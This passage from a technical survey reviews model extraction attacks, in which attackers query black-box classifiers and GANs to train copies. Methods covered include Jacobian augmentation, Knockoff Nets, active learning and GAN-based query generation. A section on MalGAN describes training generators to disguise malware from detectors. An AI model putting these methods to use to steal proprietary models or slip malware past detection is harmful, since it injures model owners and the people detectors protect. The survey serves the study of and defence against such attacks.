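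Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the surrogate's answers are from the stored ones. The usual choice for soft labels is the cross-entropy. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the target's probabilities for an input, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the surrogate's, it is

L_soft = −(t₁ ln s₁ + t₂ ln s₂ + …)

Many papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which differs from this only by an amount that the surrogate cannot change. With a hard label y, the attacker treats the target as completely certain, so only one term remains:

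L_hard = −ln s_y

The target gave the earlier photograph probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for truck. If the surrogate currently gives it 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the soft-label loss is 0.90, with a lower limit of 0.83, and the hard-label loss is 0.69, with a lower limit of zero. The slope of either loss with respect to a logit is the surrogate's probability for that class minus the probability it should match. For the soft label, the slopes are −0.165, 0.055 and 0.110, and they reach zero once the surrogate gives the target's probabilities. For the hard label, they are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so training keeps pushing the cat probability towards 1 and the other two towards zero.

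Researchers developed three main ways of choosing the inputs between 2016 and 2020. Later work has mostly refined or combined them.

### Altering a few real inputs

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with about a hundred real inputs and altered them to make the rest. They had first tried random noise, but their surrogates learned nothing from the target's answers.

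Their method is called Jacobian-based augmentation, after the table of slopes that shows how each output of a network responds to each input value. The attacker can't compute these slopes for the target, but can compute them for the surrogate. For an input x that the target has labelled y, the attacker works out whether raising each pixel would raise or lower F_y, the surrogate's probability for y. Each pixel then moves by a fixed step λ in the direction that raises it:

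x′ = x + λ · sign(slope of F_y at x)

With a step of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.4 becomes 0.5 if its slope is positive and 0.3 if the slope is negative, however steep the slope is. The attacker sends each new input to the target, adds the input and its answer to the collection, and then retrains the surrogate. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting inputs become 6,400 after six rounds.

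Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, describe the same attack with the step reversed, using the gradient of the surrogate's loss:

x′ = x + λ · sign(slope of L_hard at x)

Since L_hard is −ln F_y, it falls as F_y rises, so this step leads away from the label y. Both versions test the target along the direction in which the surrogate's answer is changing. Papernot and colleagues found that switching direction every few rounds gave a better surrogate than always stepping the same way. One possible reason they give is that repeated steps in the same direction push pixels beyond the allowed range, where they have to be clipped.

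The researchers tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers automatically and returned only labels. The target recognised MNIST digits with 94.97% accuracy. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, the surrogate reached 81.20% accuracy after six rounds. Starting from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, its accuracy rose from 18.70% to 67.00%. These surrogates would be poor copies for someone stealing the model, but they were meant for preparing adversarial examples, where the location of the decision boundaries matters more than accuracy.

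Doubling the collection every round also makes the number of queries grow quickly. Papernot and colleagues therefore doubled it for only a few rounds, then added altered copies of a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs in each later round. For example, an attacker who starts with 100 inputs, doubles them three times and then adds 400 in each of three more rounds needs 2,000 labels, instead of the 6,400 needed to double in all six rounds.

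The method works much less well on photographs. Moshruba and Parsa ran the loss-gradient version with 100 starting pictures and ten doublings, or 102,400 hard labels in total. Against an ordinary convolutional network, fidelity was 96.1% on MNIST and 77.5% on pictures of clothing, but only 24.4% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives about 10%. A variant that only shifted the brightness of each colour at random reached 30.7% on CIFAR-10.

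The starting pictures are probably the problem. A hundred photographs can't show the range of cats, ships and lorries that a CIFAR-10 classifier has to handle, and slightly altering their pixels doesn't produce pictures of different objects. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a surrogate from scratch on labels for 1,000 different CIFAR-10 photographs and reached 51% fidelity. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

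### Sending unrelated photographs

Another approach is to query the target with a large collection of real photographs, whatever they show. Correia-Silva and colleagues tried this in *Copycat CNN* (2018). According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the surrogate reached 94% accuracy with 3.4 million pictures unrelated to the task and 90% with 269,000 related ones, compared with 95.3% for the CIFAR-10 target. Correia-Silva's team concluded that random real pictures are enough, but the attack with unrelated pictures used over twelve times as many queries, so the result doesn't show that unrelated pictures are as useful as related ones.

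Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz made the approach widely known with *Knockoff Nets* (2019). Their attacker sends the target photographs from a different source than its training data, then trains a "knockoff" on those photographs and the target's predictions. The attack worked even when the knockoff had a different architecture from the target, and they estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API could cost as little as $30. They also used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the most useful photographs, which reduced the number of queries in some settings.

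In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack and examined the conditions under which it works. They built five targets from ResNet-34, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and gave the attacker the same pretrained network and 100,000 ImageNet pictures. In a second experiment, they compared soft labels with hard ones.

| Task | Classes | Target's accuracy | Surrogate, first experiment (soft) | Surrogate, second experiment (soft) | Surrogate, second experiment (hard) |
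|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The first experiment largely confirmed the original results. Normalised accuracy was 97% for everyday objects and 92% for birds, compared with 96% and 89% in *Knockoff Nets*. For eye disease, it was lower than in the original, at 75% compared with 82%.

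The traffic-sign result is the most surprising, because ImageNet's classes include none of the 43 signs. A classifier trained only on traffic signs still gives some answer for a photograph of a dog, and that answer depends on the colours, edges and shapes it uses to tell signs apart. A surrogate that already detects such features can learn from these answers how the target combines them. This probably explains much of the attack's success, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

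The soft-label scores differ between the two experiments, so the hard-label scores are comparable only with the column next to them. The bird surrogate lost two thirds of its accuracy when trained on hard labels. Atli and colleagues attribute losses like this to the number of classes, because a single label conveys a smaller share of the full answer when that answer contains 200 probabilities. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the traffic-sign surrogate, with 43 classes, lost less than one percentage point, while the CIFAR-10 surrogate, with ten, lost 17.5.

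The attack was also weaker against targets trained from scratch. A five-layer traffic-sign classifier had an accuracy of 91.5%, but its surrogate reached only 54.5%. A nine-layer CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 84.5%, and its surrogate reached 61.4%. Using a different pretrained network, VGG16, for the surrogates raised their accuracy by only two or three points. Against the pretrained targets, VGG16 surrogates still reached 90.1% and 82.9%, so a mismatch in architecture lowered surrogate accuracy far less than the change of target did. The targets trained from scratch were also smaller and had a different architecture from the pretrained ones, so it is hard to say whether architecture or training weakened the attack.

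The choice of pictures also mattered. When Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to the four other classifiers, the surrogates' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even with ImageNet pictures, the target's answers were unevenly distributed. The CIFAR-10 classifier labelled relatively few of the pictures "horse" or "deer", and the surrogate was weakest on those classes. Its accuracy was 79% on horses, compared with the target's 96%, and 95% on cars, compared with 97%. In *Dagger*, Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) name hard labels, uneven classes and mismatched architectures as obstacles to copying models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network.

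### Letting the surrogate choose

An attacker with more images than queries must choose which images to send. Researchers have long faced the same problem when human labelling is expensive. One solution is active learning, which uses a partly trained model to select the examples whose labels would improve it most. *ActiveThief* (Pal et al., 2020) applies this method to extraction, with the target labelling the examples instead of a human.

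According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the attack's best strategy for images combines two methods. The first finds images close to the surrogate's decision boundary, meaning those whose label would change after the smallest alteration. The surrogate is least certain about these images, but many of them may be nearly identical. The second method, called k-center, therefore spreads out the selection by repeatedly taking the candidate farthest from everything already chosen. For example, if the attacker has labelled a point at 0 on a line and the candidates are at 1, 2 and 9, k-center takes 9 first and then 2. The attacker trains the surrogate on the target's answers for the selected images, then uses it to make the next selection.

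With unrelated pictures and hard labels, ActiveThief's fidelity to a CIFAR-10 classifier was 64.23% after 10,000 queries, 78.36% after 30,000 and 84.99% after 120,000. With soft labels, it was 77.29% after 10,000 queries, almost as high as with hard labels after 30,000.

### How closely the inputs must match

These attacks differed in pictures, targets and budgets all at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor matters. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of the pictures directly in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, to motivate an attack that uses no real pictures. Their target classified CIFAR-10 with 95.5% accuracy. A surrogate trained on the target's answers to pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but comes from the same original collection, reached 93.5%. Pictures of house numbers from SVHN gave at most 66.6% across the training settings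 they tried. Handwritten digits from MNIST gave 37.2%.

To vary the similarity gradually, they also blended each CIFAR-10 picture with one from SVHN or MNIST. The surrogate's accuracy fell as the SVHN or MNIST picture made up more of the blend.

A target trained on SVHN was much easier to copy. A surrogate trained on its answers to random inputs reached over 84% accuracy on real house numbers, even though Papernot and colleagues had failed to copy a digit classifier with noise. This may be because Papernot and colleagues saw only labels, while distillation normally uses probabilities, which can reveal differences between inputs that get the same label. Truong and colleagues conclude that pictures similar to the target's training data are critical for complex tasks and less important for simple ones. They add that collecting suitable pictures for a complex task may cost nearly as much as training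 a model from scratch.

This fits the *Knockoff Nets* results better than it first appears to. ImageNet's exact classes may be unrelated to CIFAR-10's, but like CIFAR-10 it contains many animals and vehicles. Images of house numbers and retina scans are unrelated to the task and vary little from image to image.

The most systematic evidence comes from Oliynyk and colleagues, who trained 180 surrogates against each of three CIFAR-10 targets. Two were trained from scratch: SimpleNet, a compact network with about 5 million weights (91.76% accuracy), and a ResNet-34 with about 21 million (93.61%). The third was a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet (97.14%). The attacker saw only hard labels and had between 1,000 and 45,000 queries. The query images came from CIFAR-10, from CINIC-10 (a dataset with the same ten classes) or from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

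The table shows fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, for a smaller pretrained surrogate called ResNet-18 that received randomly selected pictures.

| Queries | Original pictures | Related pictures | Artificial pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 82.24% | 69.52% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
| 20,000 | 92.40% | 87.52% | 76.19% |
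| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

Training on 1,000 original pictures produced a better surrogate than training on 45,000 artificial ones, and 10,000 original pictures produced a better one than 45,000 related pictures. Most attackers won't have original pictures, so the middle column is probably the most relevant to a model's owner. Related photographs are easy to collect for many tasks, yet only 18% of the 44 earlier papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed had tested them.

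An attacker with related pictures may underestimate how good the copy is. After 45,000 queries, fidelity on held-out CINIC-10 pictures was 77.88%, almost twelve points lower than on CIFAR-10. With artificial pictures, the error went the other way, making the copy look better than it was. Oliynyk and colleagues infer that CINIC-10 is harder than CIFAR-10 and the artificial set easier, and advise attackers to prefer pictures at least as hard as the original ones. This advice rests on one harder set and one easier set, and the easier one was also artificial, so real pictures may have been better for reasons other than difficulty.

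Choosing which pictures to send helped less than using better pictures. With artificial pictures and 10,000 queries, a modified version of ActiveThief's strategy raised fidelity from 73.40% to 78.55%, a larger gain than from sending all 45,000 pictures. Using randomly selected related pictures instead raised it to 84.69%. With original or related pictures, the optimised attacks reported in the study gained about 0.4 to 1.7 points. At 1,000 or 5,000 queries, active learning sometimes made results worse, possibly because a surrogate trained on so few pictures was a poor guide to which others would be useful. Adding adversarial examples to the queries, an approach similar to that of Papernot and colleagues, had mixed results.

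All three targets classify the same ten broad categories, so the results may not carry over to finer distinctions, such as those among the 200 bird species for which Atli and colleagues got such a poor copy using hard labels.

### Architecture and pretraining

Earlier papers generally advised attackers to choose a surrogate at least as complex as the target. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that the surrogate should suit the attacker's data instead, because the target may be far larger than its task requires. In their experiments, matching the target's architecture was not always best. When the target was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch and the attacker had 1,000 original pictures, a ResNet-18 surrogate reached 82.50% fidelity, compared with 78.74% for a ResNet-34 surrogate. With 45,000 pictures, the ResNet-34 surrogate's fidelity was a tenth of a percentage point higher than the ResNet-18's.

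With 1,000 pictures, SimpleNet reached only 51.01%, far below the other surrogates. Pretraining seems to explain most of this gap better than limited capacity, the explanation Oliynyk and colleagues suggest. SimpleNet was the only surrogate trained from scratch, while the ResNets had already been trained on ImageNet. With 45,000 pictures, SimpleNet reached 91.41%, only two points below the others, and a lack of capacity would not normally disappear as the amount of data grows.

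The next table gives the fidelity of the smallest and largest surrogates after 45,000 queries.

| Surrogate | Pictures | SimpleNet target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | Original | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | Related | 86.38% | 85.98% | 81.73% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | Artificial | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |
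| ResNet-34, pretrained | Original | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | Related | 88.49% | 90.26% | 93.25% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | Artificial | 80.88% | 77.44% | 76.38% |

A surrogate trained from scratch copied the pretrained target less well than it copied the two targets trained from scratch, and the gap grew as the pictures became less like the original ones, reaching 17 points with artificial pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker benefits from training the surrogate the way the owner trained the target. Their figures don't support this as general advice, because the pretrained ResNet-34 was the better copy in every column and with every kind of picture, even against the targets trained from scratch. The study did not train any surrogate architecture both ways, so some of the ResNet-34's advantage may come from its size.

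Training a target from scratch does not reliably protect it from being copied. With related pictures, the pretrained surrogate had 90.26% fidelity to a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The experiments of Atli and colleagues might suggest that training from scratch does protect a target, but they used ImageNet pictures and much smaller targets, either of which could explain their weaker copies.

### Why the target's mistakes are hard to copy

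The pretrained surrogate was most faithful to the most accurate target, at least when it trained on real pictures. Two of the targets had the same architecture, so complexity alone can't explain this. Oliynyk and colleagues attribute it to surrogates learning a target's right answers differently from its wrong ones.

If a is the target's accuracy, p the share of its correct answers that the surrogate matches, and q the share of its mistakes that the surrogate repeats, then

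fidelity = a·p + (1 − a)·q

This gives a fidelity of 93.50% for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, using the figures given earlier (a = 0.9361, p = 0.9844 and q = 0.2113). A surrogate that matched every correct answer and no mistakes would have a fidelity equal to the target's accuracy, which is why accuracy looks like a ceiling. Fidelity exceeds it only if the target's mistakes that the surrogate repeats outnumber the correct answers it misses. This happened in the small exception mentioned earlier, an attack on SimpleNet in which the surrogate repeated mistakes on 1.60% of the test pictures and missed correct answers on 1.41%.

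The table shows how the surrogates' answers were distributed over the 10,000 test pictures, calculated from the published percentages. It covers ResNet-34 surrogates trained on 45,000 original or related pictures.

| Target's answer | Surrogate's answer | Original pictures | Related pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9,215 | 8,756 |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 605 |
| Wrong | Same mistake | 135 | 270 |
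| Wrong | Right | 452 | 259 |
| Wrong | Different mistake | 52 | 110 |

The surrogate trained on original pictures correctly classified 452 of the 639 pictures that the target got wrong. The two models disagreed on 650 pictures, and the target had misclassified 504 of them. The target's mistakes, on about 6% of the test set, therefore accounted for more than three quarters of the disagreement.

A surrogate learns the target's correct answers easily because they follow a pattern. It learns what cats look like from thousands of labelled pictures and classifies new ones much as the target does. The target's mistakes usually aren't backed by similar examples. If the target labels one oddly lit cat as a frog, the attacker's data probably contain many similar pictures that the target labelled correctly, and the surrogate learns from those to label such pictures as cats.

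With original pictures, the attacker may see hardly any of the target's mistakes, because the target trained on those pictures and networks usually classify nearly all of their own training pictures correctly. The surrogate then learns from almost the same labels as a model trained independently for the task. The last column of the table is consistent with this, since the surrogate trained on related pictures repeated twice as many of the target's mistakes. But that surrogate also made more mistakes overall, and some may have matched the target's by coincidence. Soft labels might convey the mistakes better because they show where the target nearly chose another class, but the study used only hard labels.

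Chance also affects what a network learns, because training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. Almost any successful run will produce a network that classifies a clear picture of a cat correctly, but this randomness can change the predicted class for an ambiguous picture. Two networks trained on identical data therefore tend to agree on easy inputs and differ on some of the difficult ones, even if their accuracy is the same.

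This randomness limited Jagielski and colleagues' attack in their experiments with clothing pictures, even though their attacker had the target's own training set. Matching the target's random seeds barely helped. Two runs with the same seeds can still differ, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time and training can amplify the tiny rounding differences.

Oliynyk and colleagues accept this finding and add that the randomness matters mainly where the target is wrong. The two explanations are compatible, since the pictures that a good classifier gets wrong are often the ambiguous ones. Together they imply that a surrogate can match nearly all of the target's correct answers and still predict its mistakes poorly, and that two surrogates with the same fidelity can differ from the target on different inputs. This matters to an attacker who wants a stand-in for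 the target rather than a working product.

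## Using a GAN when the attacker has some data

Attackers often have some suitable data but not enough of it. Researchers have tried to address this shortage with GANs, either by enlarging a small set of labelled answers or by generating more informative queries. In one design, the surrogate replaces the discriminator. The target can also be a GAN, and copying one requires a different measure of success.

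### Stretching a hundred answers

Some services allow so few calls that an attacker can't collect an ordinary training set. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, using DatumBox, an online text-analysis service whose free licence allowed 1,000 calls a day. The classifier they targeted returned only a label, subjective or objective, for each text. They sent it random tweets and gave their surrogate the counts of 1,000 frequent words in each tweet.

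A surrogate trained on 3,000 labelled tweets disagreed with DatumBox on 25.80% of test tweets. Collecting the training and test labels took 6,000 calls, or six days at the free rate. A surrogate trained on only 100 labelled tweets disagreed with DatumBox on 45.00%.

To improve on this without more training calls, the researchers trained a conditional GAN, in which both networks also receive a label. The generator takes 100 random numbers and a label, and produces a list of word counts. The discriminator takes a list and its label, and estimates whether the pair came from the 100 real tweets. After training the GAN, the attacker generates new pairs, adds them to the real ones and trains the surrogate on the mixture. DatumBox never labels the synthetic tweets, so they require no queries, but some of their labels may be wrong.

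| Real tweets | Synthetic tweets | Disagreement with DatumBox |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 45.00% |
| 100 | 50 | 31.20% |
| 100 | 100 | 27.40% |
| 100 | 150 | 29.00% |
| 100 | 200 | 28.40% |
| 100 | 300 | 31.80% |

At its best, the GAN brought the surrogate within 1.6 percentage points of the one trained on 3,000 real tweets. But the surrogate trained without synthetic data was an unusually weak baseline. The separate error rates for the two labels imply that DatumBox called 305 of the 500 test tweets subjective, so a program that always answered "subjective" would have disagreed on only 39%. Shi and colleagues attribute the worse results beyond 100 synthetic tweets to wrong labels, but part of the decline may be chance, since each percentage has a standard error of about two points with 500 test tweets.

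The GAN learned from the same 100 answers as the surrogate, so its synthetic tweets contained no new information about DatumBox. They probably helped by making it harder for the surrogate to memorise individual examples. A simpler classifier might have done as well without them, since deep networks generally need more data, but the paper includes no such comparison.

### A surrogate in place of the discriminator

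A GAN's discriminator normally separates real inputs from generated ones. In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) instead trained the discriminator to predict the target model's outputs, which makes it a surrogate for the target. Their method, MalGAN, is designed to make malicious programs that the target, a malware detector, labels harmless.

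MalGAN describes a program by 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program calls a particular operating system function. The generator takes the features of a malicious program and some random numbers, and produces a version with extra features switched on. It never switches a feature off, because removing a function call could break the program. The detector labels the generated versions and a collection of harmless programs, and the attacker trains the surrogate on these labels. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradients, and uses them to train the generator to produce versions that the surrogate scores as less likely to be malicious. Both networks keep training as the detector produces new labels.

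The generator and the surrogate don't have strictly opposite objectives, unlike the two networks in the original GAN. The generator's loss falls when the surrogate classifies malware as harmless, while the surrogate's loss depends only on whether its labels match the detector's. If the detector labels a disguised program harmless, the surrogate learns to do the same.

Hu and Tan tested this on six detectors they had trained. The detectors caught between 92% and 96% of the original test malware, but at most 0.19% of the altered versions. When the attacker and the detector had separate training data, the detectors caught at most 2.11% of the altered versions.

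They also fitted a surrogate to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and used the surrogate's gradients to alter malware one feature at a time. When they fitted the surrogate only once, the forest still caught 90.96% of the altered test programs, because these had moved away from the programs the surrogate had trained on and its predictions about them were unreliable. Refitting the surrogate as the programs changed reduced detection to 46.18% on the training malware, but detection on the test malware was still 90.12%. Updating the surrogate was therefore not enough without a generator that could apply what it had learned to new programs.

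Low detection rates don't show that MalGAN's surrogate was a good general copy of the detector. The surrogate trained only on harmless programs and malware from the generator, so it could help that malware evade detection while poorly predicting the detector's answers to other programs.

The method also assumes that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can get a verdict on every generated example. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes an improved version that relaxes the first assumption by having the attacker and the detector build their feature lists from different data. MalGAN also produces only a list of features, which someone would still have to turn into a working program. It avoids removing functions, but adding them can also break the malware. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) criticises earlier attacks for inserting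 arbitrary function calls that could do this, such as a call that ends the program halfway through.

*A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) uses a generative model as the surrogate instead of the usual classifier, and reports that this makes adversarial examples more successful.

### Searching a generator for useful pictures

An attacker copying an image classifier may have only photographs of things the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. Knockoff Nets sends these photographs directly to the target. *Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) trains a GAN on the photographs, then searches the GAN's possible outputs for pictures that the target classifies with high confidence.

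1. The attacker trains the GAN on proxy data and keeps the generator fixed from then on.
2. The attacker picks one of the target's classes, draws 30 random noise vectors and sends the target the picture generated from each.
3. Each picture gets a score, the sum of the squared differences between the target's probabilities and an ideal answer of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others.
4. The attacker keeps the ten vectors with the lowest scores, makes 20 randomly altered copies of them and scores the new pictures. The search repeats this up to ten times, or until the best score is below 0.02.
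5. The surrogate trains on the best picture and the target's soft label for it.

Suppose the chosen class is cat. A picture that gets probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for truck scores 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. If an altered copy gets 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, its score is about 0.017, and the search stops.

This is an evolutionary search, because it repeatedly selects the best candidates and mutates them. It doesn't need the target's gradients, but it needs soft labels, since a hard label wouldn't show whether a small change had brought the picture closer to the chosen class. Even if the attacker never rescores a vector, one training picture can take 30 + 10 × 20 = 230 queries. Bărbălău and colleagues set no limit on queries and aimed only for accuracy.

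The target model was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.5% accuracy. The proxy data were CIFAR-100 images, and the number of classes they came from varied between experiments. The comparison included DeGAN, which trains its generator with full access to the target's gradients.

| CIFAR-100 classes available | Knockoff Nets | DeGAN | Black-Box Ripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 80.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.3% | 76.5% |
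| 10 | 46.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 59.5% | 69.9% |

Black-Box Ripper's advantage over Knockoff Nets grew as the proxy data became less varied. The generator's unlimited supply of pictures could explain this, and so could the search that chooses among them. Other experiments separated these effects by training a surrogate on random pictures from the same GAN, without the search.

| Target's task | Proxy data | Target | Knockoff Nets | GAN without search | GAN with search |
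|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 82.9% | 87.6% | 90.0% |
| Monkey species | Celebrity faces | 77.4% | 54.7% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
| Monkey species | Cats and dogs | 77.4% | not reported | 65.0% | 71.6% |

For clothing, the GAN alone provided about two thirds of the gain over Knockoff Nets. With celebrity faces, the search provided most of the gain, probably because random pictures of faces show few of the features that distinguish one monkey from another. These accuracies come from single runs, but the twelve-point gain from searching the face generator is large.

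The pictures the search found did not necessarily look like the chosen class. The target classified one picture, of a cat surrounded by leaves and branches, as a common squirrel monkey with 99.37% confidence. Another picture began as a dog, but its snout became a red patch resembling the face of a bald uakari. Bărbălău and colleagues connect this with other research showing that image classifiers often rely on texture. A surrogate can apparently learn useful patterns from pictures that a person would say the target misclassified.

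### Keeping generated pictures close to real ones

Sun, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, looked for pictures near the decision boundary, because a surrogate trained only on clear cases may not learn where the target switches from one class to another. Their goal was to prepare adversarial examples.

In an initial comparison, a plain GAN trained on proxy data sometimes produced a better surrogate than DaST, an attack whose generator uses no real pictures. The suggested explanation is that DaST has to search the whole space of possible images, most of which are useless for training, while the GAN stays near the photographs it learned from.

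Their own method trains three networks together. The surrogate trains on the target's answers to generated pictures, and the discriminator learns to separate these pictures from a few thousand proxy photographs. The generator receives random numbers and a requested class, and trains on a sum of four losses:

- one that falls when the discriminator takes its pictures for real photographs
- one that falls when the surrogate assigns the requested class
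- one that falls as the surrogate's logit for that class and the highest other logit get closer
- one that falls as the pictures of a class spread more evenly along its boundaries with the other classes

For example, if the surrogate gives a generated picture of a cat logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the gap in the third loss is 1. Logits of 2, 1.9 and 0 reduce the gap to 0.1, so the surrogate still classifies the picture as a cat, but only just ahead of dog. All four losses depend only on the surrogate and the discriminator, so the attacker can train the generator without estimating the target's gradients. The attacker queries the target only to label the pictures used to train the surrogate.

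The table gives the attack success rate, which is how often adversarial examples made using the surrogate fool the target. Both targets classify small photographs, and the proxy data were 4,000 photographs of places.

| Source of the surrogate's training pictures | CIFAR-10, soft labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-100, soft labels | CIFAR-100, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy photographs (Knockoff Nets) | 22.04% | 16.86% | 14.24% | 8.73% |
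| DaST's generator | 32.45% | 19.34% | 26.18% | 17.27% |
| Generator with the class loss only | 18.60% | 10.16% | 3.31% | 2.38% |
| The same with a discriminator | 28.59% | 24.73% | 27.40% | 20.28% |
| All four losses | 77.54% | 75.00% | 64.08% | 61.16% |

Adding the discriminator improved the result in every column, and with it the generator beat DaST in three of the four. So staying close to real pictures plausibly helps, though not in every case. The discriminator accounts for only part of the final result. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, it added ten points, and the two decision-boundary losses added another 49.

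Knockoff Nets had only 4,000 photographs here, whereas Atli and colleagues gave it 100,000, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well it would do with a large collection. These figures also can't be compared with Black-Box Ripper's, because a high attack success rate doesn't imply high accuracy or fidelity. The two methods treat different pictures as the most useful, but they pursue different goals and neither paper compares them directly.

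### A hundred examples from the target's own data

The proxy photographs in those attacks had little to do with the target's task. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) also considers an attacker who has about 100 examples drawn at random from the target's training data. The paper's main method, also called MAZE, uses no real data. It trains a generator to find inputs on which the surrogate and the target disagree. A variant called MAZE-PD, for "partial data", also trains the generator as part of a Wasserstein GAN, so that its outputs resemble the 100 examples. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator's scores estimate how far apart the real and generated data are, which gives the generator a usable gradient even when the two are easy to tell apart.

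Across the data sets tested, normalised accuracy was 0.91 to 0.99 for MAZE and 0.97 to 1.0 for MAZE-PD, which needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries. The savings in queries are larger than the gain in accuracy, partly because MAZE's accuracy was already close to the maximum. The attack still takes many queries, since even a 24th of MAZE's default budget of 30 million is 1.25 million.

Kariyappa and colleagues also tested Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based augmentation with 100 examples, and it reached a normalised accuracy of 0.13 to 0.69. But six rounds of augmentation would have taken only about 6,400 queries, so the comparison doesn't show how much of MAZE-PD's advantage came from its GAN.

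### When the target is a GAN

A GAN that produces pictures for customers can itself be a target, even though it returns only pictures, without labels or probabilities. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models*, copied such a GAN by collecting about 50,000 of its pictures and using them in place of real data to train their own GAN, whose generator became the copy. If the owner has already published enough generated pictures, the attacker doesn't need to send any queries.

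There are no correct labels on which to score the copy. Hu and Pang used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of pictures. A pretrained network called Inception turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers describing its features. The calculation then summarises each collection by the mean μ of these lists and their covariance Σ, a table of how much the features vary and how they vary together:

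FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If one collection has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. Two collections with the same means and covariances have an FID of zero.

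In this work, fidelity is the FID between the copy's pictures and the target's, and accuracy is the FID between the copy's pictures and the target's training data. Lower values are better for both. The preprint, *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), swaps the two definitions.

The next table shows results for GANs trained on about 200,000 photographs of faces. PGGAN and SNGAN are GAN designs, and PGGAN is the stronger of the two.

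| Target | Copy | Copy to target (fidelity) | Copy to training data (accuracy) | Target to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 | 3.40 |
| PGGAN | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 | 3.40 |
| SNGAN | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 | 7.60 |

The design of the copy affected fidelity more than the design of the target did. Hu and Pang call the FID of 1.02 a perfect extraction, but FID is a much weaker test than agreement between classifiers. It compares whole collections of pictures, so a copy can score well without producing the same picture as the target from the same random numbers. The attack uses only the target's pictures, not the random numbers behind them.

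Every copy was further from the training data than its target was. When the researchers sorted the pictures into 30 groups by their features, they found that the target produced too many pictures of the common kinds and too few of the rare ones, and that the copies exaggerated this imbalance. Raising the number of queries from 50,000 to 90,000 helped only a little, reducing the best copy's distance from the training data from 4.93 to 4.44, compared with 3.40 for the target. Using the price of a Google image-analysis service as a guide, the researchers estimated that 90,000 queries would have cost $133.50.

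Real data helped more. In the preprint's experiment with an SNGAN copying another SNGAN, adding 10% of the target's training photographs reduced the copy's distance to the training data from 17.32 to 11.04, and adding 30% reduced it to 7.89, almost the target's 7.60. An attacker who also had the target's discriminator could use it to discard the least realistic generated pictures before training. Access to the discriminator is a strong assumption, since owners normally need only the generator after training.

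A copied GAN can only produce the same kinds of pictures as the target, but a thief can use it as a starting point for another model. Hu and Pang copied a StyleGAN trained on three million photographs of bedrooms, then continued training the copy on photographs of classrooms. The resulting model had an FID of 16.47, better than the published 20.34 for a GAN trained on classrooms from scratch.

### What the real data supplied

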